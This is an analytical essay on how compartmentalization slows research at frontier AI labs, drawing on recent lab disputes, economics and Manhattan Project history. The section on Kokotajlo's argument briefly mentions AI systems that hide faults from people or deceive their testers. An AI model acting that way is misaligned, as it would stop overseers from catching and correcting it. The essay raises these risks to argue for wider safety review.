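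A delay also hurts a lab less if its rivals delay too. Deutscher reported that, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. If both companies are delayed by about the same amount, neither falls behind the other, but both lose ground to Chinese labs that don't delay. Aschenbrenner described this problem as a tragedy of the commons.

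### The OpenAI dismissals

Secrecy rules can also slow work by making people afraid to talk. On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI first said the researchers had broken its protocols for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

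The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter a week later. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their warning that the firings had left former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working there. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

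OpenAI replied the next day that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust", that it had investigated before firing them, and that it had not punished them for raising safety concerns. The dispute was more sensitive because the researchers had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

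Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. But the effect on research speed may be much the same either way. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, colleagues who are unsure what the rules allow will probably be overly cautious, and may stop having some conversations that are permitted. The researchers' letter is evidence that this was happening, but they weren't neutral and had left the company by then.

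Safety researchers are especially affected by this problem because they often need outsiders to check their work. Anthropic has tried to arrange such checks openly. According to Johnson, it has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", and Amodei wants the law to require something similar of all frontier companies. Because these evaluators are authorized, researchers don't have to work out whether they may talk to them. But in a fully compartmentalized lab, an evaluator with an ordinary employee's access would see only one part of the work. To see the rest, evaluators would need more access than nearly all of the staff, which would also make them attractive targets for spies.

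### Two small groups that tried secrecy

Two small AI safety organizations adopted secrecy for another reason: they worried that their own discoveries might help others build dangerous AI.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in November 2018 that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay internal unless someone deliberately chose to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, argued that this could help the research because staff could follow an idea without worrying whether it was safe to publish or spending time explaining it to outsiders.

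Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI until 2017, wrote in a 2021 essay that researchers there had been told not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague on a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to tell an executive about their projects instead, and the executive could introduce people doing similar work. That makes one manager responsible for noticing every useful connection between projects, much as the level 5 transfer system makes Dr. Chen depend on people who do not know her work. Taylor was a critic of MIRI, and her account concerns the period before the announced policy.

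In December 2020 Soares wrote that the main research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. This failure can't be counted as a cost of secrecy, because MIRI was attempting a very hard problem with a small staff, and the programme might have failed even if its results had been published. But because most of the results stayed private, outside researchers had little chance to spot a mistake or suggest a better approach, and they still can't judge whether they would have done so.

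Conjecture, a London startup, published an internal policy in July 2022 that sorted information into public, private and secret. Private information could circulate inside the company, while secret information was only for particular people. Such a policy lets an organization keep most of its work open to its own staff and accept the drawbacks of a compartment only where it thinks the danger justifies them. The policy depends on somebody sorting ideas correctly while they are new, when their value is hardest to judge.

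Neither group measured how much its rules slowed it down. Both were also trying to keep their ideas from everyone, including frontier labs, whereas a frontier lab mainly wants to keep its own ideas from rivals for a few months.

### Why the slowdown is so hard to see

A lab could measure part of the slowdown from records it probably already has. An access-request system can log how long people wait and how often they are refused. Managers could also count repeated experiments before and after a new compartment opens. The slowdown is hardest to record when a researcher never asks a question because they don't know that another team has the answer.

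Comparing secret and open teams would not solve the problem by itself. A lab compartmentalizes its most valuable projects and tends to give them its best people and plenty of computing power, so a secret project might outpace an open one even if secrecy slowed it considerably. Introducing the same rules to similar teams at different times would give a fairer comparison, but a lab worried about spies may not want to leave half its teams unprotected for an experiment.

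Rapid progress also makes the slowdown from secrecy hard to see. METR found that Anthropic's development roughly doubled in speed in a year, and that result already includes any slowdown from the company's secrecy. If the rules slowed development by 10%, the figure Aschenbrenner assumed, development without them would have been about 11% faster, and a company whose pace had just doubled could easily miss the difference.

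## How does dividing a lab slow its research?

Compartments slow research in several ways, some of which leave no trace in a lab's records.

### Repeated failures

A failed experiment is still useful to a colleague who was about to try the same thing. In *Transforming the Pile of Junk*, Ferzacca (2020) proposes that competitors share abandoned research and failed experiments, which companies can keep as trade secrets. Compartments create the same problem inside a single company, where one team may repeat an experiment because it doesn't know another team's attempt failed.

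Suppose one team spends two weeks and $2 million of computing time finding that a new way of adjusting a model during training works on small models but makes large ones unstable. If teams in three other compartments have the same idea and can't see the result, the lab spends another $6 million repeating the experiment. Successful ideas eventually reach everyone because the lab builds them into its next model, but failures don't spread this way. Few researchers would think to write up a failure for a team whose work they know nothing about.

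A lab could keep a register of failed experiments that all its researchers can read. But a rival who stole the register would save the same money by not repeating those experiments, so the lab would have to guard the register too.

### Ideas that never meet

Some improvements depend on combining what two teams know. A data team might discover that models learn more from very long documents, while another team has a way to process long documents using little compute but no reason to think it matters. In an open lab they might learn of each other's work in casual conversation, but in a divided lab neither team knows there is anything to ask about.

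If a lab spread its insights at random over ten equal compartments, about 10% of pairs of insights would be in the same compartment, and only about 1% of groups of three. The real figures should be higher, since related work tends to stay together. The lab would be most likely to miss unexpected combinations of insights from teams that nobody thought to put in the same compartment.

### Errors that fewer people can catch

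Suppose an evaluation team sees a new model do far better on a set of mathematics problems. The data team knows that a recent batch of web pages contained those problems and their answers, so the model may have memorized them. In an open lab, someone on the data team sees the result and points this out. If neither team can see the other's work, the lab may spend months building on a method that didn't improve the model.

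Having fewer readers can make a mistake much more likely to go unnoticed. If each reader independently has a 5% chance of spotting a mistake, 60 readers will all miss it about 5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 60), while six will all miss it about 74% of the time. In practice, colleagues with similar training overlook similar things, so 60 readers from one team will miss more than this calculation suggests, and a few readers from other teams will help more than their number suggests.

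People sometimes break confidentiality rules to prevent a serious error. *Knowledge protection in firms* (2018), a study of Hewlett-Packard's research arm, HP Labs, quotes an engineer who would tell a colleague something confidential to keep the company from making a bad mistake. To do this, an employee has to know whom to warn and trust that managers will understand. At RAND's level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Researchers who have seen a company fire colleagues for allegedly sharing confidential information may also decide to say nothing.

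### Waiting for approval

In a study of HP Labs, staff more often said that restrictions caused delay than that they led to worse decisions or less creativity, the complaints the researchers had expected. In one software project, the lab put identifying tags in each copy of the source code so that it could trace a leak. The tags worked, but they held up distribution of the code and made the project take longer. To profit from their research, companies rely heavily on both secrecy and being first, so a rule that improves secrecy but causes delay makes it harder for them to be first.

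The study is thin evidence that delay is the largest cost, because it rests on five interviews at one site. HP Labs had also deliberately kept most of its research open to its own staff, so the interviewees had little experience of strict compartments. They were also more likely to report delays than missed conversations, because people can't notice a conversation that never took place.

Waits can also grow much faster than the workload. In a standard model of a queue with one approver, the average wait is the average handling time multiplied by *r*/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of time the approver is busy. If a request takes half an hour to handle on average, the average wait is two hours when the approver is busy 80% of the time and nine and a half hours when the approver is busy 95% of the time. Adding a second approver would remove most of that delay but give one more person access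 to the secrets.

Informal contact can shorten the wait for access. At HP Labs, a researcher who lacked access to something could ask a colleague, who would explain the proper way to request it. A researcher who waits one day after every four-day experiment runs that line of research at 80% of its former speed, but loses less overall if they have other work to do while waiting.

### Managers who cannot see where effort should go

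Someone in every lab has to decide which team gets the next 10,000 chips, and in a divided lab that manager may not be able to see every project. Suppose ALPINE is about to finish a training method that will make another team's project pointless. A manager who can't see ALPINE's work will keep giving chips to the other project instead of stopping it.

The usual way to connect work across compartments is to let a few senior people see everything. Like MIRI's executives, they must then notice the useful connections themselves, though they usually know the details less well than the researchers do. Even when they spot a team that needs help, moving people between compartments is slow. At OpenAI, two ChatGPT engineers joined the Codex team the day after it asked for them, but at a level 5 lab, the same move between top compartments could require a formal review and a cooling-off period.

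### Staff who leave or never join

Level 5 may require researchers to live on site and get permission to travel, and many of them could find a well-paid job without such conditions. Secrecy also affects people who stay. Slepian, Anicich and Halevy write in *Secrets at work* (2024) that it creates social divides between those who must keep a secret and those who aren't allowed to know it. But being trusted with a secret can bring a sense of purpose as well as stress, Harrison writes in *Office Confidential* (2024).

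Suppose lockdown raises the share of researchers who leave each year from 10% to 20%, and each replacement waits eight months for a clearance. The lab then loses about another 7% of its research time to the wait, even if it finds equally good replacements immediately. That figure excludes the loss from people who never apply because the rules put them off. Researchers who leave also sometimes take what they know to a rival, so harsh rules could cause some of the leaks they are meant to prevent.

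### Half a million pairs

A lab of 1,000 people contains 499,500 pairs of colleagues who could talk to each other (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2). If the lab splits into ten equal compartments, each has 100 people and 4,950 pairs. That leaves 49,500 pairs, or about 10% of the original.

Output should fall by much less than 90%, because most of the lost pairs never discussed their work. If each researcher regularly exchanges ideas with 20 colleagues, the lab has only 10,000 active pairs, and ten compartments have room for all of them. The loss depends on where the lab draws the boundaries. Random boundaries would separate about 90% of the active pairs, but boundaries that follow existing teams might separate only 20%. If official summaries then preserved half the value of the lost exchanges, the lab would lose 10% of the value of its internal contact. Its output would probably fall by less than that, since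 researchers also do a lot of work alone.

A lab can also build one small compartment instead of ten. If it separates the 50 people who know a particular breakthrough from the other 950, it divides 47,500 pairs of colleagues, less than 10% of the total. Aschenbrenner recommends a complete lockdown, but this smaller compartment is closer to his observation that only dozens of people need the details of any one breakthrough.

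The main weakness of these calculations is that they count every conversation as equally valuable, because a rare exchange between distant teams may be worth more than another one between neighbouring teams.

Drug companies offer some evidence, because they put up similar walls when they work with partners who compete with each other. *Knowledge Behind Firewalls*, a study of 95 such companies, reports that these partners press the company to limit what its own inventors can share. At Sangamo BioSciences, for example, shared patents connected all 18 inventors in 2003, but a year later the inventors formed two groups with no links between them. Across the sample, a 1% fall in connections among inventors was associated with a 1.33% fall in the quality of inventions, measured by citations in other companies' patents, according to *In Alliances, Information Firewalls Can Backfire*, from the McCombs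 School of Business.

This suggests that the lost connections mattered, but the researchers inferred the barriers between inventors from names on patents, and inventors can stop working together for other reasons. The figure also can't predict the effect of a large reorganization, because it would imply that losing 90% of connections lowers quality by 120%, which is impossible.

### When computing power is scarce

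Researchers need computing power (compute) to test their ideas. If they already have more good ideas than they have compute to test, losing, say, 10% of their time will slow the lab's research by less than 10%.

In a simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of effective labour multiplied by the square root of compute. Effective labour is the useful work that remains after delays, lost contact and departures. If compartments reduce effective labour by 30% and compute stays the same, output falls by about 16%, because √0.7 is about 0.84.

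The square-root rule assumes that labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 under the square-root rule and lower when the inputs are harder to swap. At lower values, the loss depends on which input is scarcer. The table shows how much output falls after a 30% loss of effective labour, using the standard constant-elasticity formula with equal weights. "Scarce" means the lab has half as much of that input, relative to the other, as a balanced lab would.

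| Elasticity of substitution | Labour is scarce | Balanced | Compute is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (square-root rule) | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 29% | 21% | 4% |

If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, a lab with too few researchers loses almost the full 30%, while a lab with too few chips loses very little.

Evidence on which case applies is mixed. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour and compute replace each other. In their basic model, the two were good substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing ever more compute, they were complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. Data on four companies over ten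 years are too limited to settle the question.

Spending suggests that both compute and skilled researchers are scarce. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of its released models. In June 2025, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A company that makes such offers must think a few particular people are very hard to replace, even if it has plenty of researchers overall. Compartments that kept those few from seeing each other's work could slow research more than the average loss of labour suggests.

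As AI agents take on more research, labs may move towards the right-hand column of the table, because they can add agents faster than they can train people. But agents also run on chips, so a lab that uses them to replace lost human work has less compute left for experiments.

Scarce compute also makes duplicated experiments more harmful. If teams waste 10% of the lab's compute on experiments that others have already done, and effective labour still falls by 30%, output falls to √(0.7 × 0.9), or 79%, of its former level. The duplication raises the loss from 16% to 21%. A lab short of chips can therefore tolerate slow approvals better than repeats of failed experiments, and should put more effort into sharing negative results than into speeding up every request.

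### The economics of secrets inside a firm

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary companies, where the usual fear is that a competitor will hire someone who knows the company's secrets. In *Keeping Organizational Secrets*, Liebeskind (1997) divides a firm's protections into rules, compensation schemes and structural isolation. Rules can specify where employees work and whom they may talk to. Compensation schemes give employees a reason to stay, such as shares they receive only after several years. Structural isolation separates people or units so that fewer people know the secret. Liebeskind concludes that these protections are difficult and costly, so firms should use them sparingly. For an AI lab, paying the few people who know a valuable method to stay may slow research less than isolating them, although payment won't stop someone who spies out of conviction or under threat.

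Companies can also use compartments to make up for weak legal protection. *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* argues that stronger legal protection leads companies to share more internally, because a leak then does them less harm. Stronger laws may help a lab that worries about a domestic competitor, but an American lawsuit is little threat to a foreign intelligence service.

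Rønde's *Trade Secrets and Information Sharing* (2001) models a company whose employees may leave for competitors. Limiting how many employees know a secret can be profitable even when it makes production less efficient, and it is most profitable when the loss of efficiency is small and competition is neither very weak nor very tough. A likely reason is that a leak does little harm when competition is weak, and when competition is very tough, a rival would earn too little from the secret to pay much for the employee. The point about tough competition doesn't apply to a state that wants AI for military power, because it may pay far more than the secret would earn on the market.

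Rønde also finds that a company does better to give employees different information than to give some employees more than others. A rival then has to hire several people to get the whole secret. Baldwin and Henkel give an example from eighteenth-century Saxony. When the inventor of Meissen porcelain was near death, the ruler had him teach one successor the formula for the paste and another the formula for the glaze, so that neither could make porcelain alone.

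An AI lab can similarly separate its data recipe from its model design, but it can't usefully split an idea that fits in a few sentences. The lab also needs to keep inventing, whereas the two porcelain makers only had to repeat a known process.

#### Cells and hubs

In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) ask which members of a criminal group should know about which others. Sharing information builds trust and helps the group work together, but it also lets the police learn more from each arrest. A 2006 draft of the paper illustrates this with four people, A, B, C and D. The group gains 1 when one person confides in another and loses 2 for each person the police catch. Catching a confidant also exposes everyone who confided in that person.

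A and B each have an independent one-in-four chance of being caught. If A confides in B, the added risk is that the police catch B when they would not otherwise have caught A. The expected loss is 2 × ¼ × ¾, or 0.375, which is less than the gain of 1. The same holds if B confides in A, so the two should confide in each other.

C can then confide in D or join A and B. Because A and B know about each other, the police expose both if they catch either, which happens with probability 1 − (¾ × ¾), or 7/16. So if D's chance of being caught is below 7/16, C should confide in D, and the group works best as two separate pairs. If C and D each have a chance above 7/16, each should confide in A or B, and that pair becomes the group's hub.

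Baccara and Bar-Isaac suggest that the same trade-off applies to companies worried about rivals poaching their staff, including in research departments. For a lab, the model supports separate teams when everyone is about equally vulnerable, and a small coordinating group when a few people are much harder to recruit or hack than the rest. But a lab that followed the model would probably have too little contact between researchers. In the four-person example, a second confidant adds no benefit, but a researcher can learn something new from each of many colleagues.

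### Too few people to check for danger

Daniel Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that secrecy would leave too few people to catch a lab's mistakes about whether its AI is safe. He expects the first company with AGI to hide it for some months while using it to speed up its own research. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Insiders would hesitate to consult outside experts for fear of leaks.

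The danger is greater than in ordinary research because some faults might lead an AI system to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Kokotajlo argues that even one such fault could be catastrophic once the system is more capable than the people overseeing it.

Kokotajlo would have companies publish their best internal test results and a detailed case for why their systems are safe, which employees could criticize in public. Companies would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. Kokotajlo thinks this would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to the problem. Going from 30 reviewers to 10,000 wouldn't catch 300 times as many faults, since many reviewers would find the same ones. The larger gain may come from adding people with different training and no stake in the company's success.

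Kokotajlo accepts that this would give rivals some information sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm. He thinks China's government will probably find out anyway, as Stalin found out about the atomic bomb while most of Congress still didn't know. Security experts at major labs have told him that China has probably penetrated those labs already, according to the introduction to an interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*. He would still keep model weights from terrorists.

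The best reply came from a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, who pointed out that American companies don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Rivals would learn from internal test results which research directions work, and the results would help them raise money to pursue those directions. Access to the models would also make distillation easier. The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much this would speed up rivals, which neither of them estimated.

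This reply is a stronger objection to publishing performance figures and opening up the newest models than to publishing a safety case, which Kokotajlo says would do little to help a competitor build a better system. A lab could therefore let outsiders examine its safety case while keeping its training methods in compartments. That separation is harder to maintain when reviewers find something wrong. To learn why a model deceived its testers, for example, they may need to know exactly how the lab trained it, and each reviewer who learns this is another person who could leak it.

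## Did compartmentalization delay the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it from September 1942, divided it into compartments and thought this made the work safer and faster. Leo Szilard, one of its physicists, told the US Senate that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months. Both men had a stake in the answer, and they were mostly talking about different years.

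### Groves's rule

Most of the project's effort went into making explosive material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235 (U-235), the kind that suits a bomb, and it is very hard to separate because it behaves almost exactly like the rest. Huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did the separating. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned ordinary uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. The Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago did the research behind the reactors, and the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico designed the weapons. At its peak the project employed 160,000 people in 39 states and Canada, according to Isenstein (1995), in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?*

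Groves wanted each of these people to know everything their job required and nothing more. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how the Army took a policy that had mainly covered research and applied it to nearly everything. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Engineers split up plant blueprints so that nobody could learn much from one sheet. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment at the same site. At one uranium plant, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

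Sites that needed each other's results had to agree in writing on what they could exchange. In June 1943 Groves settled the terms for Chicago and Los Alamos with the two laboratories' directors, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The agreement named the people who could exchange information and barred them from sharing some information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss the most sensitive questions. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer found the contact between sites inadequate.

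In his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves justified compartmentalization as "the very heart of security". He also wrote that it improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting", since the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

The second reason has some merit. Norman Hilberry, Compton's right-hand man in Chicago, had worked near Szilard before the war and described him in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Norman Hilberry's Interview (1965)*. Szilard would arrive each morning with new ideas and tell people to forget the experiments they were just starting, which he had talked them into the day before. One colleague learned to tell him what the experiment was and then order him out of the room. But this example concerns only one very distracting man, and Groves did not compare teams that worked with and without compartments.

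Groves also relaxed security when it threatened the schedule. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared, despite investigators' alarm at his Communist associations, because he thought Oppenheimer was essential to the project. RAND's level 5 does not allow such exceptions to its strictest rules.

### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard testified on December 10, 1945, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." He said nobody had put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

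Szilard said that American scientists should have realized by the autumn of 1940 that they could produce enough U-235 for bombs, but that they instead learned it from the British in the middle of 1941, according to Leviero's New York Times report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. He said that if they had worked it out themselves, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe in June 1944. The Associated Press quoted his best guess as "about the spring of 1944".

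The Associated Press also reported that he blamed Army officers, but the Army did not take over until 1942. The rules in force in 1940 came from the National Defense Research Committee, a civilian body that absorbed the government's uranium committee that June. It copied the armed services' security regulations, including strict compartments and clearances for all staff.

Szilard's two "two's" were the amount of U-235 a bomb needs and the amount a plant could separate. Harold Urey, a chemist at Columbia University, was working on separation. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, also at Columbia, were trying to start a chain reaction in ordinary uranium. Szilard (1968) says in *Reminiscences* that Urey was under orders not to discuss with them whether substantial amounts of U-235 could be prepared. As a result, no physicist could tell the government that a bomb was practicable, and both projects kept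 a low priority.

If Szilard remembered the order correctly, the rule separated the people who should have been talking, but it is much less clear that a conversation would have produced the answer. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, had worked out in March 1940 that a bomb might need only a small amount of U-235. They did the calculation on paper, using an estimate for a quantity that nobody had measured well. American physicists had no formal compartments before June 1940 and could have done the same calculation then, but they didn't. Fermi and Szilard could also have done it afterwards without asking Urey anything.

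The British did compartmentalize their scientists to some extent, although Szilard praised them for not doing so. Frisch and Peierls had time to think about atomic bombs partly because security rules kept them out of radar research, and the committee that took up their idea excluded them from its early meetings because they were foreigners.

A better-documented delay came after the British had concluded that a bomb was possible. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Birmingham, flew to the United States in August 1941 to find out why the Americans had shown so little interest in the British findings. By Oliphant's account, Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American uranium committee, had locked the papers in a safe without showing them to the committee's members. But Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, received the British report and had it checked. By early December, the National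 Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes, Compton's review committee had confirmed that a bomb was theoretically possible. Briggs therefore delayed the work by a few months at most.

#### Other reasons for a slow start

Szilard's memoir describes long delays unrelated to compartmentalization. Between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Fermi was waiting for $2,000 worth of graphite and had turned to studying cosmic rays. Compton's predecessors had no laboratory of their own, and officials doubted that the work would produce results.

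Then in June 1940 Briggs dissolved a technical committee that included Szilard, Fermi and their colleague Eugene Wigner. He feared that Congress would investigate if the government spent half a million dollars on the advice of recent immigrants and the idea failed. Szilard says this stopped uranium work for six months, but he was on the payroll of a new government contract by November 1, so the delay was closer to four and a half months. Briggs worried more about embarrassment than spying, but a lab that excluded foreign nationals could lose time in much the same way.

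Secrecy had also nearly kept Szilard and Fermi out of a meeting about their own results that spring. Alexander Sachs, an economic adviser to an investment company who had taken the physicists' case to President Roosevelt, asked Briggs whether the two men would attend. Briggs replied that the matter was secret and they should not be included. Sachs objected, and both men attended.

#### Fourteen months at most

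Szilard's dates let us reconstruct his estimate. The United States decided to pursue a bomb in earnest in December 1941 and tested one 43 months later, in July 1945. The same 43 months starting in October 1940 would have ended in May 1944, which fits his guess of spring 1944. His argument therefore supports a delay of about 14 months, but only if every later step would have taken as long as it did.

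That seems unlikely. In October 1940 nobody had yet identified plutonium, and Ernest Lawrence had not begun the work that led to Oak Ridge's electromagnetic separation plant. The United States was also at peace, and officials who feared justifying half a million dollars to Congress would hardly have approved a project that eventually cost nearly $2 billion. Fourteen months is better read as the maximum delay, and compartmentalization can account for only part of it.

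Neither Szilard nor Groves was a neutral witness. In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves recalled a warning from James Conant, a senior science official, that Szilard had wanted scientists to run the whole project. In October 1942, Groves drafted a letter proposing that the government intern Szilard for the rest of the war, but a telegram from Compton stopped him from sending it, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*.

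Szilard became the policy's chief critic, although he had pressed Fermi not to publish the graphite result that might have helped Germany. The official 1945 history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, traces the first efforts to restrict publication largely to foreign-born physicists centred on him. He wanted to keep results from Germany while still sharing them with colleagues.

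### What set the date

After 1942, the bomb's date depended largely on how soon the plants could produce enough material. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4% of the project's spending, and Oak Ridge and Hanford for more than 80%. The historian Stanley Goldberg defended Groves on this basis, arguing in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that the scientists' contribution was crucial but only one of many critical components. Isenstein's profile of Goldberg describes Groves as a brilliant organizer who broke an enormous job into manageable pieces and put them back together.

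The plutonium work kept close to its timetable. In May 1942 Compton promised officials a chain reaction by the start of 1943, a gram of plutonium by the start of 1944 and a kilogram by the start of 1945. Hilberry recalled that the chain reaction came on December 2, 1942, the gram on Christmas Eve 1943, and the kilogram about two weeks late. He joked that DuPont, which built and ran the Hanford plant, might have met the last date too if anyone had told it what Compton had promised.

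This record makes a large delay in plutonium production after May 1942 less likely, but doesn't rule one out. Compton may have allowed for the existing restrictions when he chose his dates, or an open project might have finished before those dates. Hilberry was also recalling these events more than 20 years later.

Uranium enrichment ran into more trouble. The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge forced uranium gas through a barrier with microscopic holes. Groves told an interviewer, in another recording at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that at one point he could have reported to President Roosevelt only that his people could not get the barrier developed. K-25 did not begin to enrich uranium until early 1945. By then, Los Alamos had largely settled the design of the uranium bomb and was waiting for enough enriched uranium, so faster research on that design would have saved almost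 no time.

The plutonium bomb was different. Its designers were solving problems until shortly before the test, so a slower laboratory might well have delayed it.

Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, gives more attention to the people who lived under the policy. Shapin writes in a review of the book that many of the project's own elite scientists were the most important people whose knowledge it restricted. This is compatible with Goldberg's argument, because Groves could build factories quickly by dividing up the work while making life harder for the researchers. The delay would depend on whether the factories or the researchers finished last.

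Compartmentalization also had uses that had little to do with German spies. British officials found that the Americans used it as a convenient excuse for withholding information from an ally, and Groves applied it to members of Congress as well. Some of the restrictions on contact therefore brought diplomatic or political advantages, and a lab that only wanted to stop leaks would not have to copy them.

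### The Navy's hot pipes

Thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson developed for the Navy, is the clearest case of a useful method arriving late. He put a liquid uranium compound in the narrow gap between two tall pipes, one inside the other. Steam heated the inner pipe and water cooled the outer one. Molecules containing the lighter U-235 drifted slightly towards the hot wall, where the liquid rose, so the liquid at the top became a little richer in U-235.

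The Navy wanted uranium to power submarines. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962), records that Roosevelt told Bush in 1942 to keep the Navy out of the bomb project. Groves nevertheless visited Abelson's laboratory that September, and the project's advisers studied Abelson's method early in 1943. They asked whether it could enrich uranium all the way to bomb grade, and set it aside because that would have taken far too much steam and time.

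In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer learned that Abelson was building a larger plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. Abelson later said he had got word out by meeting a naval officer in the balcony of a Washington theatre. Oppenheimer saw that Abelson's method only had to do the first small part of the enrichment. If it raised the share of U-235 from 0.71% to about 0.86%, each kilogram of uranium sent to the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge would contain about a fifth more U-235, and the plant could produce correspondingly more. He wrote to Groves in April.

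Groves approved a plant in June 1944. To save time, the builders copied Abelson's Philadelphia plant 21 times, for a total of 2,142 columns, and took steam from the power station intended for K-25. The first columns ran in September, but leaks kept the plant from working fully until March 1945. It is usually estimated to have brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. Groves later wrote that he would have built a bigger and better plant much sooner if he had appreciated the method.

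About 17 months passed between the early 1943 review and the decision to build, but this delayed the bomb by much less than 17 months. Suppose thermal diffusion had raised the electromagnetic plant's output by a fifth from the day it opened in early 1944. The electromagnetic plant would then have finished the Hiroshima uranium at the point when it had actually made about 83% of it. Making the full amount took roughly 18 months, and output was rising steeply, so the last 17% took less than three months and probably only some weeks. A thermal diffusion plant built earlier would also have needed its own boilers.

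Compartmentalization was only partly to blame. Groves and his advisers knew about the method but misjudged it, because they treated the ways of enriching uranium as competitors instead of stages in one process. But few people were in a position to correct them. The engineers at the electromagnetic plant, who knew best how useful slightly enriched uranium would be, presumably had little chance to hear about Abelson's columns. The man who realized the methods could be combined was running a different laboratory and was not responsible for producing uranium.

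### Green water at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalization also put the Oak Ridge plants at risk of an accident. Richard Feynman, who had worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described the risk in a 1975 lecture, "Los Alamos from Below".

Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to Oak Ridge to check how the staff were handling uranium. He saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and they told him they would handle it the same way once it was enriched. The Army had told the plant's managers roughly how much U-235 a bomb needed, and the managers had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never have that much in one place.

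They did not know how water would affect the uranium. Hydrogen in water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split U-235. A bare sphere of U-235 metal needs about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but U-235 dissolved in water can need less than one. A chain reaction in the solution could kill people nearby with radiation and shut down part of the plant, though it would not explode like a bomb.

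Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant at Oak Ridge and note where uranium would collect, while groups at Los Alamos calculated how much could safely be kept together. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge to explain the results. The Army had considered the behavior of neutrons too secret for the plant's staff, so he needed permission to explain it to them. Oppenheimer had told him to say, if anyone refused, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood the danger. The officer in charge asked for five minutes to think and then agreed. Engineers redesigned the storage and handling arrangements.

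Feynman told this story some 30 years later and enjoyed making the Army look foolish, so the dialogue may not be exact. He gave no figure for lost time, and the warning came before any accident, so the episode is better evidence of a danger than of a delay. It also shows how need-to-know can go wrong, because officials thought the staff only needed to know a safe quantity, when they also needed to know about water.

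### Inside the fence

Groves wanted compartments within Los Alamos too, but most of its scientists preferred a complete exchange of information. Oppenheimer wrote a memo looking for a compromise, and Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* reproduces it.

Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse who had come as associate director, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about a month. In his letter to Oppenheimer, he called the security policy morbidly depressing and complained about talk of censoring mail and telephone calls and cutting staff off from the outside world. He had been shocked to hear Groves reprimand Oppenheimer for discussing a technical question with Compton, who headed the laboratory working out how to make their plutonium. He thought the policy left Oppenheimer trying to do an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

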